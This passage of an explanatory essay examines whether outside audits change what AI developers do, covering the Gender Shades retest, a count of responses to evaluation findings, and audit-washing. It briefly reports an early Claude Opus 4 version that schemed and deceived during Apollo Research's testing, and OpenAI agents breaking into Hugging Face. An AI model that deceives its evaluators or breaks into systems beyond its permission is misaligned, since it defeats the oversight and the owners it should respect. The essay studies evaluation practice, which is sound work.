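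A safe harbour can fail because of how it is drafted. For example, if its rules forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, a researcher who does so to show that the safeguards are weak has broken the rules. A safe harbour also binds only the company that offers it. When a researcher investigates an AI agent that has broken into somebody else's website, the website's owner may also have legal claims, which the developer cannot waive.

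## Do published audits change what developers do?

Some published audits have led developers to fix their products within months. There is less public evidence of this for general-purpose models, because developers have rarely announced a specific fix and credited the outside evaluator who found the problem. The best early measurement of an audit's effect involved a narrow tool, software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph.

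### Gender Shades and the retest

In May 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three of these products, made by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, on photographs of members of parliament, roughly balanced by gender and skin tone. All three made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru sent their study, Gender Shades, to the companies in December 2017 and publicly named the companies the following February.

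All three companies audited in *Gender Shades* released new versions: IBM after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Megvii after 190. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error for darker-skinned women, 2018 |
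|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4% |

The audit probably contributed to the improvements. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned it when they announced their updates. It also named several competitors at once, so each would look worse if only the others improved.

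The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence than it looks in the table. Nobody ran the test on their products in 2017, so those products may have improved just as much from a worse start. Buolamwini and Gebru also chose which companies to name, partly by market share. Two companies are also a very small comparison group.

IBM's own figures show why an outsider should do the retest. IBM built a similar set of photographs and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of the rate Raji and Buolamwini measured, but it counted only the answers its software gave with at least 99% confidence.

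The improvement also covered only one task. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition algorithms, many of them on whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. Developers can fix the fault an audit measures and leave a related one unfixed, which is a bigger problem for a model with thousands of uses.

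### What followed 179 serious findings

For general-purpose models, the broadest evidence comes from reading companies' announcements, which is less reliable than repeating the tests. A November 2026 paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, covers 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations since March 2023. It identifies 1,120 distinct findings and classes 211 of them as adverse results about a particular model or developer that could be a credible safety hazard under developers' own published frameworks.

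Of the findings the team checked for a company response, 179 met its preset criteria for significant risk. The team counted a response only if the company publicly documented a specific and proportionate measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly credited the finding. The team found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings (86%). Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

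Using the developers' own frameworks makes it harder for companies to dismiss the findings as trivial. But the definition of a response is strict, so a company that quietly fixes a fault counts as having done nothing. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154 faults with no recorded response, the true response rate would be 102 out of 179, or 57%, instead of 14%. The 14% could also be too high, since a company may credit an outsider for a fix it had already planned.

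Whether a developer counts as responding to an audit can depend on how a response is defined. Megvii cut its error rate for darker-skinned women by about 30 percentage points, more than Microsoft or IBM, but seemed the least responsive of the three in the English-language sources that Raji and Buolamwini searched. It would probably have counted as not responding under the Belfer definition.

Public evidence also leaves out unpublished evaluations. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) notes that developers of the most advanced models largely control what outsiders assess and what they release. Companies may have fixed problems in unpublished reports more often than those in published ones, because a cooperative developer can fix a fault before release. They may also have fixed them less often, because nobody outside was watching.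 The 86% figure is therefore good evidence that the public usually can't tell whether a company acted, but much weaker evidence that companies failed to act.

### Three outside findings

In July 2025 CAISI, the US government's AI testing institute, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate websites for its user. Under some conditions, an attacker could have taken over the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other sites. In September, OpenAI wrote that it had fixed both flaws within one business day of CAISI's report. This is about as clear a case as there is of outside testing leading a developer to change its product, though the fix came before the public knew of the problem.

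Apollo Research tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 before its release in May 2025. The model schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, even internally. Anthropic said it later fixed a fault in that version. It released an improved model and published Apollo's advice in the system card. It is unclear how much Apollo's testing contributed to the improvements, because developers normally keep changing a model before release.

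The effect of METR's May 2026 criticism of Anthropic's argument about automated research is harder to trace. Anthropic had already released Claude Opus 4.6, so the criticism could not have delayed it. The criticism may have led Anthropic to argue its case better in its next risk report, but METR's agreement with that report's conclusion doesn't show that the criticism had this effect.

An accident can affect developers more visibly than a report. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) dates METR's first assessment inside a developer to March 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit evaluators more widely only in September, two months after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. METR's earlier work showed that such access was possible, but the break-in gave the companies a much more urgent reason to offer it.

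### When the company's own tests stop a model

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own tests raised safety concerns. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Two months later Anthropic announced a six-week delay for its next frontier model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was prepared to extend the delay if safety and security had not improved enough by January (CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026).

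A developer loses much more by shelving a model than by fixing two security flaws. Internal testers are better placed to get a model shelved, because they see it months before most outsiders do and report to the people who decide on its release. But the company also sets the standard a model must meet for release, and can lower it under commercial pressure without telling anyone.

Outside audits may still have influenced these decisions. A developer that expects METR or Apollo to find a fault has more reason to look for it first. The Belfer count would not include this effect, because the outside auditor would have nothing left to find.

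### Which routes need publication?

Auditors can most directly change what a developer does by telling its engineers what they found, and a confidential report is enough for that. Confidentiality is also safer until a flaw is fixed, because publishing a method of attack would help attackers. AISI describes its role partly as a "constructive partner" whose results help developers decide whether their safeguards are sufficient. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public evidence METR could release.

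A private report works only if the developer wants to act on it, and it may not reach other developers whose models have the same flaw. A speaker in the FAR.AI talk *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* said that people who find flaws in AI models tend to keep quiet, email one company or post on social media. None of these reliably warns every affected developer without also alerting attackers, but a shared confidential channel could.

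An audit can embarrass a developer only if it is published, and embarrassment works best when readers can compare companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades developers from A+ to F, which journalists and employees can understand at a glance. Embarrassment gives a company a reason to improve its grade, but that is useful only if the grade measures something important. Embarrassment also has less effect when a developer can redact the most damaging evidence.

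Large customers and insurers can act on a confidential report. A bank can ask to read one before it signs a contract, and an insurer can refuse cover or raise the premium. A clinic or a school without that bargaining power has to rely on what the auditor publishes.

A regulator can also act on a confidential report if it receives the whole document and has the power to order changes. Publication still helps because, if the regulator does nothing, journalists and legislators can ask why. Where the law gives officials only a redacted copy, as the Illinois Act does, publication and official review may both fail to change what developers do.

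A judge can order a company to hand over an unpublished audit, but people are unlikely to sue over a fault they don't know about. A published finding gives them a starting point and makes it harder for the company to claim ignorance. But the risk of being sued also discourages companies from publishing, and may be one reason so few employers in New York posted their hiring audits.

Evaluators could measure how many more flaws developers fix when the flaws are published as well as reported privately. They could report 100 minor flaws to developers in private, publish a random 50 of them, and retest all 100 six months later. If developers had fixed 40 of the published flaws and 25 of the others, publication would account for about 15 extra fixes. The method would suit factual errors or biased wording, but using it for instructions that help someone build a weapon would be reckless.

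### The charge of audit-washing

Audit-washing means using a weak audit to gain trust that the audited company has not earned. Goodman and Tréhu warned of this early, in the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), writing that a poor audit is at best meaningless and at worst excuses the harm it should have reduced.

One of their examples is a privacy assessment Google submitted to the US Federal Trade Commission, which suggested perfect compliance even though courts had ruled against Google during the same period, including in cases suggesting that it had broken federal wiretapping law. Such an assessment checks a company against its own goals, as the Illinois audit partly will.

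Facebook's civil rights audit shows a different failure, because nothing obliged the company to follow the auditors' advice. Facebook, now Meta, commissioned the audit in 2018 under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups. The 89-page final report, published in July 2020, criticised the company harshly. Its chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, promised to adopt more of the auditors' proposals but not all of them. Laura Murphy, who led the audit, later defended its "tangible outcomes", and Facebook did promise to hire a senior civil rights official. A company can still get more credit than it deserves for commissioning an audit, even when the audit is honest and changes some things.

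A weak audit can lead readers to trust a model more than they should. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20% of models are unsafe, and a weak audit passes every safe model and 95% of the unsafe ones. About 19% of the models that pass are still unsafe, so readers learn almost nothing from a pass. If the audit had passed only 10% of the unsafe models, about 2.4% of the passing models would be unsafe. A hospital that mistakes the weak audit for the strong one will underestimate its risk roughly eightfold, and may skip tests it would otherwise have run.

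More recent critics go further. In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) call current approaches potentially "actively harmful" and say that industry-led audits undermine other efforts. The forum post *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* objects that evaluators let companies continue until someone proves a model dangerous, when companies should have to prove it safe.

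The post is right about who bears the burden of proof, but evaluators did not cause this. In the United States, no general law makes a developer prove that a model is safe before release, and closing every evaluation organisation would not create one. The objection is stronger if evaluations make legislators think they don't need to pass such a law. Developers do use outside evaluations to support their own case. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), for example, describes them as additional evidence for claims about capabilities and safeguards.

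### Do weak audits lead to better ones?

Supporters reply that auditors can't become good at the work without doing it. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) argues that professional standards, independence and trust develop as auditors and the people who rely on them work together over a long time. METR's history fits this. Its predecessor tested GPT-4 in 2023, and by 2026 METR had staff working inside Anthropic. Weak laws can also prompt stronger ones. Three weeks after Illinois's governor signed its audit law, a New York legislator introduced a bill that would close several of that law's gaps, though the bill has not passed.

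Gujarat's pollution audits are the best evidence that audits don't always improve with practice. They were still dishonest after thirteen years and improved only under new rules. A weak audit regime seems more likely to improve if someone measures its errors and can change its rules.

If weak audits build capacity, each new round should catch more of the faults that a second team finds on rechecking the work, and developers should fix a growing share of those faults. If the audits are mostly audit-washing, they will keep missing the same kinds of fault while companies cite them more often in sales material and in arguments against regulation. Repeating the Belfer count and retesting the models every year would help show which is happening.

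It is easier to test whether weak audits create unearned trust. Researchers could give purchasing managers at hospitals and banks the same description of an AI product, and give half of them a summary of a weak audit as well. If the managers who received the summary asked fewer safety questions or cancelled their own tests, that would be a harm that the benefits of capacity-building would have to outweigh. If they recognized that the audit was weak and still checked the product, the charge of audit-washing would be much less convincing.
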